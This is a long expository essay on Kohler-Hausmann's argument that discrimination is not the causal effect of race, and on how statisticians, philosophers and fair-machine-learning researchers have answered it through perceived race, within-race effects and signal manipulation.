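# How causal inference and fairness scholars have answered Issa Kohler-Hausmann's critique of causal models of discrimination

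## Kohler-Hausmann's argument that discrimination is not the causal effect of race

American law forbids treating people worse "because of" their race. Courts and social scientists commonly read those words causally, so that an employer discriminates against a Black applicant if the same applicant would have got the job had he been white. Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a professor of law and sociology at Yale, calls this view the counterfactual causal model of discrimination. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), she argued that the model is wrong about both what race is and why discrimination is wrong. Scholars in statistics, philosophy of science and fair machine learning have taken positions on her argument.

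### The model under criticism

The counterfactual causal model takes its notion of a cause from the potential outcomes framework, a way of defining effects that the statistician Donald Rubin did much to develop. Take a unit u, say a patient, and two conditions to which a researcher could expose it, a treatment t and a control c. The framework gives the unit two outcomes, Yt(u) under the treatment and Yc(u) under the control, and defines the causal effect of t on u as the difference between them:

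Yt(u) − Yc(u)

Nobody can observe both terms, since a patient either takes the drug or does not. Researchers therefore assign the treatment at random, or match treated and untreated units on every relevant variable, and then take the average difference between the groups. Both methods estimate a quantity that makes sense only if u remains the same unit under t and under c, and much of the dispute over race is about whether that condition holds.

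When the treatment is race, t might be "Black" and c "white", and the outcome might be a job offer or an arrest. The US National Research Council used this definition in a 2004 report on measuring discrimination. The report illustrated it with Dr. Seuss's story of the Sneetches, creatures who enjoy privileges only if they have a star stamped on them. Researchers cannot assign a race to a job applicant, so they vary the signs of race instead. In an audit study, they send decision-makers matched people or résumés that differ only in such a sign. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) ran the best-known one, mailing employers comparable résumés under white-sounding names such as Emily Walsh and Greg Baker or Black-sounding names such as Lakisha Washington and Jamal Jones. The white-sounding names drew 50 percent more callbacks. On the usual reading, this gap is the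 effect of race alone.

Kohler-Hausmann accepts that audit studies can supply evidence of discrimination, but she rejects the usual account of how they do so.

### The first version, on policing

Kohler-Hausmann (2015) first made the argument in *Detecting Discrimination In Policing (Or, The Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking…)*, a blog post published that August for a symposium held a year after the protests in Ferguson, Missouri. She took the police precinct as the unit and the Black or Hispanic share of its residents as the treatment. Her legal example was *Floyd*, the lawsuit against New York City's stop-and-frisk programme. The city argued that the programme did not discriminate if the racial make-up of an area no longer predicted stops after analysts controlled for crime, patrol strength and social conditions.

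In her figures, precincts where at least 75 percent of residents were Black or Hispanic had an average rate of violent felony complaints 2.6 times the rate in precincts at least 75 percent white, and none of the white precincts reached the average of the Black and Hispanic ones. Poverty and unemployment followed a similar pattern over four censuses. An analyst who adjusts for all these differences removes the conditions that made race matter in New York. Kohler-Hausmann wrote that if the Black share of a precinct were no longer correlated with disadvantage, the category would mean something different and would no longer have the same effects. In her view, a court that finds no discrimination after such an adjustment has decided what the state is responsible for but presents that decision as a measurement.

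The *Floyd* plaintiffs won because the racial pattern remained after controlling for other variables. The same analysis might have failed in a more segregated city with few or no Black neighbourhoods that resembled white ones on the measured variables.

### Why manipulation is not the difficulty

Statisticians doubted that race could be a treatment long before 2015. Paul Holland argued in 1986 that an attribute cannot be a cause in an experiment, because a unit whose attribute changed would no longer be the same unit. He and Rubin summarized the rule as "no causation without manipulation". Timing is another problem, because if a person acquires a race at birth, then schooling, income and manner of speech all come after the treatment, and a researcher who controls for them removes part of the effect she wants to measure.

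Kohler-Hausmann thinks this debate has been framed in the wrong terms. The inability to carry out a manipulation is a practical limit, and people have found ways around it. In "White Like Me", a 1984 *Saturday Night Live* sketch, Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up and travels around New York as a white man. A shop gives him a free newspaper, passengers start a party when the last Black passenger leaves his bus, and a bank lends him $50,000 without collateral or identification. Audit studies also vary perceived race, but more carefully. In 2011, James Greiner and Rubin stated the logic of this approach formally, with the decision-maker as the unit and the candidate's perceived race as the treatment, which can vary and begins at a definite moment.

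This move does not answer Kohler-Hausmann's own objection. She argues that a researcher can speak of a treatment only if they can say what belongs to it and what does not, so that two units can differ in the treatment alone. Her example is the effect on a nation of being Germany rather than Uruguay. If a researcher controls for history, institutions, language and culture as confounders, nothing recognisable as Germany remains to have an effect. She holds that the same is true of race in the United States, because it has shaped where people live, which schools they attend and what medical care they get from before birth until death.

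Redefining the treatment as the decision-maker's perception of race does not help, she argues, because a candidate's race affects how decision-makers interpret the candidate's credentials. Her example is a high school diploma. A researcher who wants a Black and a white candidate to have equal schooling can list a diploma on both résumés, but segregation has left large average differences between schools in Black and white neighbourhoods, so an employer may interpret the same diploma differently depending on the candidate's race. If the researcher gives the Black candidate a diploma from a well-known, mostly white school, the employer may suspect affirmative action. An integrated school is a strange choice in a city that has hardly any. The researcher can defend any of these designs, but only by relying on knowledge of what race means in that city and on a view about what employers may fairly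 consider.

If she nonetheless cancelled every such difference, only skin colour and other outward signs would remain, along with a notice to the employer that none of the usual associations apply to this candidate. Kohler-Hausmann argues that only this remainder could serve as an isolated treatment, and that it is not race, at least for a constructivist.

Constructivism is the view that racial categories come from history rather than biology, in the American case from slavery, colonisation, immigration law and segregation. Most social scientists say they hold this view, but it has a thin and a thick form. Thin constructivists say that a society has picked out certain features of appearance and ancestry and sorted people by them, and that race consists only of those features. Thick constructivists say that race also consists of social facts such as neighbourhood, schooling and status. Kohler-Hausmann's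 argument needs the thick form, because a thin constructivist can grant that history made skin colour important and still say that a researcher who varies skin colour varies race. In the 2019 article, Kohler-Hausmann contrasts constructivism with biological views of race and takes constructivism to mean the thick form, so the article's case against the thin form has to rest on its account of why discrimination is wrong.

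### Discrimination as a thick ethical concept

Kohler-Hausmann counts discrimination among what the philosopher Bernard Williams called "thick ethical concepts". People use words for these concepts, such as "coward" and "brutality", to describe and judge something at once, whereas they use "bad" and "right" only to judge. A person can call an act bad while knowing little about the society in which it took place, but needs to know about that society's institutions to call it chivalrous or pious.

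Kohler-Hausmann argues for this by comparing race with freckles. An employer who turns away freckled applicants is being irrational, perhaps unkind, but no country amends its constitution to prohibit it. Turning away Black applicants is a different order of wrong because of what being Black has meant in housing, work, schooling and policing. If race were only pigment, she says, nobody could explain the difference. She therefore defines discrimination as an act or practice that relies on, or helps to reproduce, some part of what makes up a social category, in a morally objectionable way. Applying the definition requires an account of the category and a moral theory of what people are owed given that the category exists. She leaves both as "black boxes" for others to fill, so the article offers no test that a court could apply.

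On this account, "because of race" states a constitutive relation, in which one thing is part of what another is. A wine glass breaks because a spoon hit it and also because it is fragile. The blow is an ordinary cause, while the fragility lies in how the glass is made up and explains why a blow could break it. When someone says a driver escaped a speeding ticket because he is white, Kohler-Hausmann takes "because" in this second sense, as pointing to a presumption of innocence that is part of what whiteness is in America.

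Kohler-Hausmann uses an imaginary island to argue that a counterfactual test misses what makes an act discriminatory. The island's upper class, the Royals, wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement when a Royal comes by. A visiting anthropologist could take away a walker's cape and stick and record that people now stay on the pavement. But to call stepping aside debasement, rather than a sensible way to share a narrow path, the anthropologist would have to know what a Royal is. Similarly, Murphy would have paid for the newspaper without his make-up, but that fact alone does not make the shopkeeper's gift discriminatory.

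In Kohler-Hausmann's best example, a man and a woman apply for jobs with identical résumés, wearing identical skirts, and employers call the man back less often. The experiment is formally perfect, but whether it has found sex discrimination depends on what it means socially for a man to wear a skirt and on what dress an employer may fairly expect. The example makes it hard to deny that researchers use social knowledge and moral judgement when they choose what to hold equal. It does less to show that causation has no place in the definition of discrimination, because one could say that discrimination requires both a difference made by sex or race and a judgement that the difference is wrongful. The freckles argument is open to a similar reply. A thin constructivist can say that the social meaning of skin colour might explain why acting on skin colour is so grave without being part of what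 race is.

If her account is right, it undermines a basic distinction in American law. Courts separate disparate treatment, which they understand as an outcome that race caused, from disparate impact, in which a neutral rule disadvantages one group more than others. Kohler-Hausmann thinks the two cannot be separated on this basis, because some of the supposedly neutral factors are part of what makes up race. She allows that lawmakers may have other reasons to treat the two differently.

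### The search for "similarly situated" white targets

The practical stakes are clearest in a series of federal prosecutions in which undercover agents or informants recruited people to rob a drug stash house that did not exist, then arrested them. In one case, ten fictitious kilograms of cocaine triggered a mandatory minimum sentence of 20 years. In eighteen such cases in the Southern District of New York, none of the 95 defendants was white.

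Defendants who alleged racial targeting usually had to show that the agents had passed over "similarly situated" white people. In the New York litigation, where Kohler-Hausmann had submitted an expert report, the judge refused to order the government to hand over its records, partly because the defendants had no evidence that any white person with a comparable record had told an informant about robbing drug dealers without being targeted in a sting. The judge also noted that co-conspirators, not the government's informant, had recruited 76 of the 95. A federal appeals court was less strict, allowing limited discovery where twenty stings had produced 75 Black defendants, 13 Hispanic ones and 6 non-Hispanic whites.

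In Chicago the defendants did get records, and the two sides' experts disagreed about what to control for. The defence expert matched people on many characteristics to imitate random assignment of race. The government's expert answered that the controls had to capture every underlying difference between the groups, including willingness to rob a stash house, and pointed out that about 75 percent of people arrested for armed home invasion were Black. The judge wrote that it was time for such cases to end but rejected the discrimination claim, in part because it lacked a suitable white comparison group.

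Kohler-Hausmann says that the experts conflated two questions: what the defendants' racial make-up would have been if agents had chosen among Black, Hispanic and white candidates identical in every other respect, and what it would have been if the agents had chosen fairly. The first question can be answered only after someone decides which respects count, and the counterfactual causal model sets no limit on the list. A government's expert can always add another variable that is unequally distributed among racial groups because of history. This is a serious objection to the way courts have used the model, but it is weaker evidence that race cannot be a cause at all, because a defender of the model could agree that the Chicago analysis controlled for too much and propose a shorter list.

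### The argument from modularity

The 2019 article dealt with treatments and experiments. An essay in Phenomenal World (October 2019) applied the objection to causal diagrams. It argued that a diagram showing race as a single node, separable from socioeconomic status or school performance, rests on a mistaken theory of race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) made the full argument in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*. Lily Hu was then a doctoral student in applied mathematics and philosophy at Harvard.

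They criticized the structural causal model, the approach of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which each variable is a function of its causes. A standard example concerns graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants were admitted. The gap disappeared within departments. It arose because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. The model has two equations, D = f(S) and A = g(S, D), where S is sex, D is department and A is admission. An analyst finds the direct effect of sex by fixing D, as if everyone had applied to mathematics, and then changing S. This works only if the model is modular, meaning that the analyst can change one part without changing the rest.

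Hu and Kohler-Hausmann first test that assumption on religion. In their example, a diagram shows being Catholic as a cause of attending Sunday Mass, believing in papal infallibility and baptising infants. An intervention then sends all Catholics to a Saturday Shabbat service instead of Mass. If the diagram is modular, "Catholic" still means what it meant, and being Catholic still has its other effects. They find this absurd because Mass is part of what Catholicism is. Their claim is about the social category, not individual Catholics, who can skip Mass for years and remain Catholic. They compare the intervention to removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule, which leaves a hydroxide ion and no water to study.

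Sex works the same way, they argue. Part of what it means to be a man or a woman in this society is that more men than women apply to study mathematics and that people associate mathematics with men. On their view, an analyst who sets department choice (D) equal therefore changes sex (S) as well. She learns how women would fare in a world where sex meant something else, but the lawsuit or audit concerns how they fare in this one. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose adding "constitutive diagrams" to the existing tools. These would show the practices and beliefs that make up a category, so that analysts can ask how its meaning would change if one of them changed. They describe what such diagrams are for but give no rules for calculating with them.

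They also ask what sex must be for sex discrimination to trouble people the way it does, rather than defending constructivism at length. Their example, attached earlobes, serves the same purpose as freckles did in 2019. This leaves the same room for a thin constructivist.

The philosopher Milan Mossé and co-authors, who reject the conclusion, have reconstructed the reasoning in four steps, here put in terms of race:

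1. A person suffers racial discrimination only if race caused the worse treatment.
2. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if it is modular, so that one can intervene on race alone and trace what follows.
3. Socially constructed race is not modular, because anyone who intervenes on it also changes the social facts that make it up.
4. Causal models therefore cannot represent racial discrimination.

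Kohler-Hausmann takes the first step from the people she is criticising and concludes that their definition has to be abandoned. She does not hold that step herself, at least where "caused" has its counterfactual sense. Her argument first relies on thick constructivism in the third step.

Greiner and Rubin had in effect denied the first step before she wrote, as had the political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow in 2016. They argue that the cause can be a decision-maker's perception of race, or one component of race, rather than race itself. Other critics accept that race must make a difference but deny that a fair comparison has to hold everything else equal, the requirement that led her to the bare signs of race. Pearl, the philosopher Naftali Weinberger, and Mossé and co-authors defend causal models of discrimination against the second and third steps, which concern what a cause must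 be and whether race, as a social construct, can be one. The conclusion most threatens work on fair machine learning. Counterfactual fairness, for instance, requires that a prediction about a person stay the same in a model where that person's race or sex is different, so it needs a model in which such a change makes sense.

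## Perceived race, and whether all else must be held equal

Statisticians had a defence of causal models before Kohler-Hausmann published her critique. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, defined the treatment as a decision-maker's perception of race. If a prosecutor first perceives an arrested man's race when opening his file, the man's schooling, income and criminal record all come before the treatment, so a researcher can hold them equal.

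Kohler-Hausmann replied in 2019 that this proposal assumes every decision-maker has the same concept of "Black" and of "white", and that it does not matter how the decision-maker came to perceive race. Much also depends on the moment from which the researcher measures the effect of perceived race. In a 2015 case about a North Carolina sheriff's office, the government's expert analysed 20,059 traffic-stop forms to see whether being Latino affected what happened after a stop. The judge complained that the expert had not controlled for matters such as how drivers behaved towards the deputies. On Greiner and Rubin's approach such controls are a mistake, because deputies learn these things after seeing the driver, and the driver's ethnicity may already have influenced what the deputies noticed and wrote down.

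Starting the analysis at the encounter also leaves out whatever made the groups' circumstances differ beforehand. Greiner and Rubin accept this, and Kohler-Hausmann quotes their remark that much depends on a willingness to "exonerate the decider" from responsibility for earlier events. She doubts that anyone applies this rule consistently, since an employer who dislikes Black applicants also learned that dislike from earlier events but still counts as discriminating.

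Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, defend causal research by treating race as a bundle of elements that researchers can study separately, rather than as one fixed characteristic. A summary quoted by Wasow (2015), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks' featured on Vox*, lists skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status among these elements. A researcher can expose decision-makers to a single racial cue, or compare members of one racial group who differ in a single element. These designs make the causal question answerable by narrowing it to the effect of one cue or element instead of race as a whole.

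### Prosecutors' charging decisions

In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) applied the perceived-race approach to a prosecutor's office in a large US county. Prosecutors' records cover only people the police have arrested, and the police may have discriminated in making those arrests. Other researchers had warned that such records cannot be used to detect discrimination without implausible assumptions. Gaebler and colleagues replied that the officer's and the prosecutor's perceptions of a person's race are separate treatments. The arrest comes after the officer's perception but before the prosecutor's, so a study of the prosecutor can take the arrest as given.

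Let Y(b) be the charging decision if the prosecutor perceives the arrestee as Black, and Y(w) the decision if the prosecutor perceives the same arrestee as white. The estimand is the average of Y(b) − Y(w) among arrested people. To estimate it from records, the researchers need a condition that they call subset ignorability:

Y(z) ⊥ Z | X, M = 1

Here Z is the race the prosecutor perceives, z is either of its values, X is the set of recorded case features, and M = 1 means the police made an arrest. The condition is that, among arrested people with the same recorded features, perceived race must be unrelated to how the prosecutor would decide under either perception. It fails if, for example, prosecutors rely on witness statements that the analyst lacks and that are more common in white people's cases. Each combination of features must also include both Black and white arrestees. The analyst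 can then compare the two groups' charging rates within each combination and average the differences. In the researchers' simulations, this method recovered the true effect even when arrests and police reports were discriminatory, provided the analyst had everything the prosecutor saw.

The real data covered 25,918 felony arrests of Black and non-Hispanic white people between 2013 and 2019. Prosecutors charged 51 percent of the Black arrestees and 50 percent of the white ones. A regression that adjusted for criminal history, alleged offences, location, weapons and other features estimated that perceiving an arrestee as Black lowered the charging rate by 0.8 percentage points (95% CI for the change: −1.8 to 0.2). Gaebler and colleagues concluded that perceived race had limited effects on charging in these cases.

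Their data lacked some of the information prosecutors use, such as forensic evidence, so they calculated how strong a missing factor would have to be to change the result. A factor as informative as criminal history could not reverse the sign of the estimate, but one as informative as the alleged offences could, and in an extreme scenario the effect could exceed 13 percentage points.

Gaebler and colleagues also limited their claims. In drug possession cases, prosecutors charged Black and white arrestees at nearly the same rate, yet 62 percent of the charged cases involved a Black person, far above the Black share of the county's population. The researchers wrote that such charging could have an unjustified disparate impact even if prosecutors felt no animus.

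### What a prosecutor perceives

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) use this study as their main example in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*. They still think it is wrong to define discrimination as an effect of race, but they accept the definition for the sake of argument. They then ask what the treatment consists of, that is, what a prosecutor perceives when perceiving race.

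They begin with an invented society that divides people into witches and muggles and defines a witch as anyone who weighs less than a duck. A visiting anthropologist shows its members a woman who moves her lips and waves a small stick. One group sees her with a pointed hat and warts, the other sees her without them, and the anthropologist records whether they scream. If the hat and warts affect only what viewers believe about the woman's weight, then the two groups see the same action performed by women of different weights. More plausibly, one group sees a witch casting a spell and the other sees a woman talking to herself. The anthropologist cannot say what she has compared without a theory of what witches are in that society.

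Hu and Kohler-Hausmann hold that race works in the same way. They cite psychological research in which people were more likely to see a push as violent when the person pushing was Black, and more likely to classify someone as white when the person wore high-status clothes. On their account, a prosecutor does not perceive a race and, separately, a criminal record. The prosecutor perceives a Black person with no prior arrests, or a white person with no prior arrests, and the absence of arrests means something different in each case because Black people face a higher risk of arrest. They therefore rewrite the usual estimand,

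E[Y(D = b, X = x) − Y(D = w, X = x)],

where D is perceived race and X the other facts in the file, as

E[Y(D = b DX = bx) − Y(D = w DX = wx)].

DX is a single variable representing the facts as they appear when they belong to a person of a given race. It is written without a comma to avoid suggesting two separate perceptions.

Their clearest example is the place of arrest. Suppose a researcher writes in the files of a Black and a white arrestee that each was arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black neighbourhood of Brooklyn. The two are now alike on paper, but to the prosecutor the Black arrestee is "expected" there and the white arrestee "unexpected".

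This undermines Gaebler and colleagues' distinction between discrimination by prosecutors and the accumulated effects of earlier discrimination. Past policing affects whose cases reach prosecutors, but it also helps shape what prosecutors associate with being Black. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that researchers who hold the facts in a case file equal are making a moral judgement about which similarities entitle people to equal treatment. If prosecutors should allow for how discriminatory policing lengthens Black people's records, then charging white arrestees more often than Black arrestees who have the same record need not be discrimination against white people. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that empirical tests of discrimination are possible, but ask researchers to state and defend the theories of race and of fair treatment behind the tests. They leave their own theory of fair treatment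 to later work.

The new notation does not change the calculation, because both formulas compare decisions about a Black and a white arrestee whose files record the same facts. If prosecutors read the same record more harshly when the arrestee is Black, the estimate already includes that difference. The rejoinder matters more for interpreting a result near zero, which could mean that prosecutors ignore race, or that they make allowances for over-policing while judging Black arrestees more severely on other grounds. It could also mean that they treat equal records the same way when fairness requires something else.

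The economist Evan Rose found a way to measure part of the problem. In *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research* (2022), Rose cites Kohler-Hausmann and agrees that no experiment could isolate race, because changing someone's perceived race means changing at least one other thing about them. In Rose's model, perceived race depends on everything a decision-maker observes, including clothes and speech, so making people alike on more characteristics may also make them seem less racially different.

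Rose tested this on 1,905 Americans from a long-running survey. Black respondents earned roughly 25 percent less than white ones, and controls for demographics, education and test scores reduced the gap to about 5 percent. The same controls shrank the difference in how often listeners classified the two groups' recorded speech as Black, from 28 percentage points to 11. If employers judged race entirely by speech, the controls would explain about half of the wage gap rather than four fifths. That assumption is extreme, but Rose uses it to illustrate how controls can remove some of the racial contrast that a study is meant to examine. Rose still thinks researchers can detect discrimination if they find a cue that changes only perceived race or defend a claim about what ought to matter to the decision, such as the claim that drivers caught at the same speed should get the same ticket.

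### Letting other traits vary with race

Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, argues that both sides unnecessarily assume that an effect of race must be defined by holding all else equal. Sen and Wasow therefore study one cue at a time, while Kohler-Hausmann and Hu conclude that the effect of race as a social category does not fit the potential outcomes framework. Leavitt drops the assumption and keeps the effect of race as a social category within that framework.

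A study of hiring in France illustrates a drawback of requiring all else to be held equal. To separate the effect of religion from that of origin, researchers compared job applicants of Senegalese descent who appeared to be Muslim with others who appeared to be Christian. But French arguments about discrimination mostly concern Muslims of North African origin and Christians of European origin, and the study included neither group.

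In Leavitt's framework, a decision-maker encounters a file with a race z, coded 1 or 0, and a profile v of other traits, such as neighbourhood and criminal record. Write ȳ(z, v) for the average response if every decision-maker received that file. The all-else-equal effect compares files that have the same profile and then averages over profiles with one set of weights, ρ:

AEE = Σ ρ(v) [ȳ(1, v) − ȳ(0, v)]

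The within-race effect gives each race its own weights, q₁ and q₀, which might be the actual distribution of traits in each group:

AEWR = Σ q₁(v) ȳ(1, v) − Σ q₀(v) ȳ(0, v)

For the prosecutor, the all-else-equal effect might compare a Black and a white arrestee who were both in Brownsville. The within-race effect gives more weight to comparing a Black arrestee in Brownsville with a white one on the wealthy Upper East Side. Researchers can also mix the two. A study of police use of force might hold equal whether a civilian carried a weapon while letting dress and neighbourhood vary with race.

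These definitions require that any race can be combined with any profile. Leavitt defends this requirement by arguing that descent, actual or presumed, determines who belongs to a racial category, even if the category also consists of the traits associated with it. On this view, a white man arrested in Brownsville is atypical but still white. In Sen and Wasow's image of race as a bundle of sticks, the traits are the sticks and membership is the string around them. Someone who thinks the traits also determine who belongs would reject this argument, but Leavitt notes that Hu herself ties the marking of racial categories to appearance and supposed ancestry.

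One randomized experiment can estimate both effects. If every decision-maker has the same chance of receiving each file, those who receive a given file differ from the rest only by chance, so their average response is an unbiased estimate of ȳ(z, v). Both effects are weighted sums of these averages, with weights the researcher chooses. The experiment needs to include only the files with positive weight.

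Researchers usually also make race independent of the other traits in the files. Leavitt shows that unbiased estimates do not require this. When researchers take their weights from the design, as they nearly always do, making race independent results in the all-else-equal comparison. Leavitt cites a review of articles using conjoint experiments, which vary many traits at once. In 88 percent of the articles, every value of every trait had the same probability, and fewer than 4 percent gave a theoretical reason for their choice in the main text.

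### The campaign-speech experiment

As an example, Leavitt reanalyses an experiment by Zárate and colleagues on whether Hispanic voters prefer Hispanic candidates. Hispanic adults read about a state representative, either Josh Martin, described as white, or Josué Martínez, described as Latino. They then heard a speech either entirely in English or with two sentences of Spanish spoken in an American or a native accent, and rated the candidate on a scale from 0 to 1. The same voice actor made all the recordings.

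Leavitt took the weights from 49 Anglo and 77 Hispanic candidates for the US House of Representatives who ran Spanish-language advertisements between 2010 and 2018. The main comparison therefore leaves out the speech in English.

| Candidate | Rating, non-native Spanish | Rating, native Spanish | Weight, non-native | Weight, native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Hispanic | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
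| Common weights | | | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The all-else-equal effect applies the common weights to the difference within each accent:

0.48 × (0.49 − 0.49) + 0.52 × (0.62 − 0.63) ≈ −0.01

The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.03, so there is no detectable preference. The within-race effect first averages each candidate's ratings with that group's own weights:

- Hispanic: 0.17 × 0.49 + 0.83 × 0.62 ≈ 0.60
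- Anglo: 0.96 × 0.49 + 0.04 × 0.63 ≈ 0.50

The difference is 0.10 (95% CI 0.04 to 0.15). Leavitt concludes that Hispanic voters reward Hispanic candidates, and that the reward depends on speaking Spanish with a native accent, as most of those candidates do.

The table can also be read as showing an effect of accent rather than race. Within each accent, the candidate's race makes almost no difference. Native Spanish raises the Anglo candidate's rating by 0.14 and is 79 percentage points more common among the Hispanic candidates. Multiplying the two gives 0.11, slightly more than the whole within-race effect of 0.10. Any label equally correlated with accent would produce a similar number, even if voters ignored the label. The 0.10 is a causal effect, because it measures how the same voters would respond to two different mixes of candidates. But the experiment cannot establish that it is an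 effect of race, which depends on the claim that speaking native Spanish is part of being Hispanic. Leavitt draws that claim from research on Latino politics.

The contrast between finding a preference and finding none also depends on leaving out the comparison in which both candidates spoke English. Zárate and colleagues found a preference for the Hispanic candidate in that comparison, so an all-else-equal effect that gave it enough weight would be positive.

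Leavitt reanalysed the same experiment using respondents' answers about which race they took the candidate to be. He estimated the effect of perceived race on ratings among people whose perception the name and racial label would change. He did this by dividing the effect of the name and label on ratings by their effect on perceived race. In English, perceiving the candidate as Hispanic raised ratings by 0.14 (95% CI 0.08 to 0.20), while in either kind of Spanish the effect was indistinguishable from zero. This method assumes that the name and label change no other impressions among people whose perception of race stays the same. Among people whose perception of race does change, other impressions may change with it, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would expect.

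The answers about perceived race support their account of perception more directly. Although respondents had read that the Anglo candidate was white, 35 percent took him to be Hispanic when he spoke native Spanish, compared with 8 percent when he spoke English.

### Who decides what may vary

Leavitt's framework incorporates much of what Kohler-Hausmann asked for. Researchers must decide which traits belong to a racial category and which differences may justify unequal treatment, and they cannot settle either question from the data. Leavitt says that the choice of effect is often normative, but that the statistical inference after that choice is not. The framework contradicts Kohler-Hausmann's 2019 claim that race cannot be a treatment in a counterfactual model. It is easier to reconcile with what she and Hu wrote in 2024, when they accepted empirical tests based on explicit theories of race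 and fairness. Leavitt credits them with writing down one comparison in which other traits vary with race, though they presented it as the one that constructivism requires.

Leavitt leaves open which of these effects should go with which conception of discrimination. Suppose a prosecutor looks only at criminal records and would charge any two people with the same record alike, so the all-else-equal effect is zero. If Black arrestees have longer records because the police patrol their neighbourhoods more heavily, the within-race effect is positive. A court would probably call this disparate impact, though Kohler-Hausmann doubts that the law can separate disparate impact from disparate treatment in this way. A mixed effect that holds records equal would also be zero, but choosing it assumes that prosecutors may fairly rely on those records.

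## Race as a variable in a causal model

Leavitt, like Greiner and Rubin, works within the potential outcomes framework. Other critics of Kohler-Hausmann defend structural causal models, in which race is a variable with effects of its own. They have to answer the modularity argument, that nobody can change race alone if the model's other variables are part of what race is. Their replies differ mainly in how much of her thick constructivism they accept.

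### Causes that nobody can manipulate

Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, rejects the rule that there is no causation without manipulation, and he does so without taking a view on constructivism. In his framework, a variable is a cause if other variables respond to it. Sex is a cause because height and hormone levels respond to it, whether or not anyone can change a person's sex.

Pearl's main example is obesity. The epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman had argued that the effect of obesity on mortality is undefined, because two ways of reaching the same body mass index, such as diet and exercise, can lead to different risks of death. Pearl answers that the expression P(mortality = y | do(obesity = x)) refers to a minimal, hypothetical intervention that sets obesity to x and leaves everything else intact, including the processes that respond to obesity. He compares obesity to the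 air pressure in a tyre. Nobody can change the pressure without changing the volume, temperature or amount of air, but pressure still affects how bumpy the ride is.

Pearl does not discuss Kohler-Hausmann in this paper, but it suggests the reply that race is a cause because employers, police officers and landlords respond to it. That is a good answer to Holland, whose objection Kohler-Hausmann had already set aside. Her own objection concerns the "everything else" that a minimal intervention is supposed to leave intact. If neighbourhood and schooling are part of race, an intervention on race cannot leave them unchanged.

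Pearl comes close to this problem when he says that obesity should ideally be a vector, a list of many factors that the intervention sets at the same time. One could treat race the same way, with neighbourhood and schooling on the list. But then these factors could not also appear in the diagram as effects of race, as they usually do in diagrams of discrimination.

### Names as signals of race

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, grants that race is socially constructed but denies that it consists of the traits by which people recognise it. The argument starts from what researchers change in an audit study. Bertrand and Mullainathan, for example, changed the names on résumés, but they wanted to learn about race.

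An ordinary intervention in a causal model makes a variable depend only on the intervention, not on its usual causes. Randomized trials work because of this. If a coin toss decides who takes a drug, taking it no longer depends on how ill the patient was. But a name is informative about race only as long as names depend on race. If an intervention assigned names without regard to any other fact about people, the names would lose that information.

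Weinberger therefore describes the experiment as a signal manipulation. Let C be the category (race), S the signal (the name) and Y the outcome (a callback). Outside the experiment, S is s when C is c, and s′ when C is c′. The researcher keeps the applicant's race at c, changes S from s to s′, the value it would have had if the applicant's race had been c′, and records what happens to Y. If race can affect callbacks only through the name (C → S → Y), the change in Y is the whole effect of race on callbacks. If race also affects callbacks through qualifications, the change in Y is the effect along the path through the name.

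The experimenter swaps names at random, as in any experiment on names, but chooses them differently and may draw a different conclusion. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose theirs using birth-certificate data and a survey. They left out Maurice and Jerome, disproportionately Black names that respondents did not identify as Black.

The same idea applies to a study in which nobody altered any signal. Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared racial disparities in police traffic stops by day and by night, assuming that officers cannot see a driver's race in the dark. On Weinberger's account, darkness blocks the signal. A larger disparity by day is evidence that race influences whom the police stop.

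Weinberger prefers this account to Greiner and Rubin's perceived race, partly because an audit study can reveal discrimination even if no one knows how many people sat on the hiring committee or when each of them noticed the applicant's race. Perceived race also cannot simply replace race in a diagram where race affects hiring through qualifications as well, since the current employer's perception did not affect how the applicant acquired those qualifications. But the names that Bertrand and Mullainathan rejected support Greiner and Rubin's view, because they show that a signal of race must be perceived as well as accurate. Jerome was a fairly good guide to race in the birth records, but it was useless in the experiment because employers would not have read it as a Black name.

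Weinberger uses the art market to show that something can be socially constructed without consisting of its signals. Buyers pay far more for an original than for a nearly identical forgery, and this difference in value is a social fact. A researcher can't turn a forgery into an original to test the effect of authenticity, but could list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. Authenticity is still more than the listing, because buyers care whether the painting is genuine.

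The comparison between race and a painting's authenticity suits thin constructivism better than thick. Society makes authenticity valuable, but who painted the picture is a fact about the past that does not depend on the market. On the thick view, society also creates the racial category itself. Weinberger acknowledges that membership of a race is less clear-cut than authenticity, but thinks people can still distinguish what race is in a society from how someone perceives it on a given occasion. One consequence of this distinction, which Weinberger calls potentially controversial, is that an employer who rejects a white applicant in the mistaken belief that he is Black may not have racially discriminated against him.

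Weinberger also reinterprets Kohler-Hausmann's island of Royals, arguing that giving a commoner a cape and a stick is a good test of whether pedestrians treat Royals and commoners differently. An investigator who was unsure would need such a test, though it would not show why Royals have their privileges or whether those privileges are wrong.

Signal manipulation works less well as the number of signals grows. It is easier with a résumé, which shows the employer very little, than with a politician's debate performance. After the first presidential debate of 2016, academics staged a play in which a man copied Hillary Clinton's words and gestures and a woman copied Donald Trump's. Many in the audience liked the male "Clinton" less than they had liked the real one, and some wondered why he smiled so much. A fairer test might have him smile less, but then almost any gesture might need adjusting.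 In such cases, Weinberger says, asking how Clinton would have fared as a man becomes nearly the same as asking how society treats male and female politicians, and the causal question loses its clear meaning.

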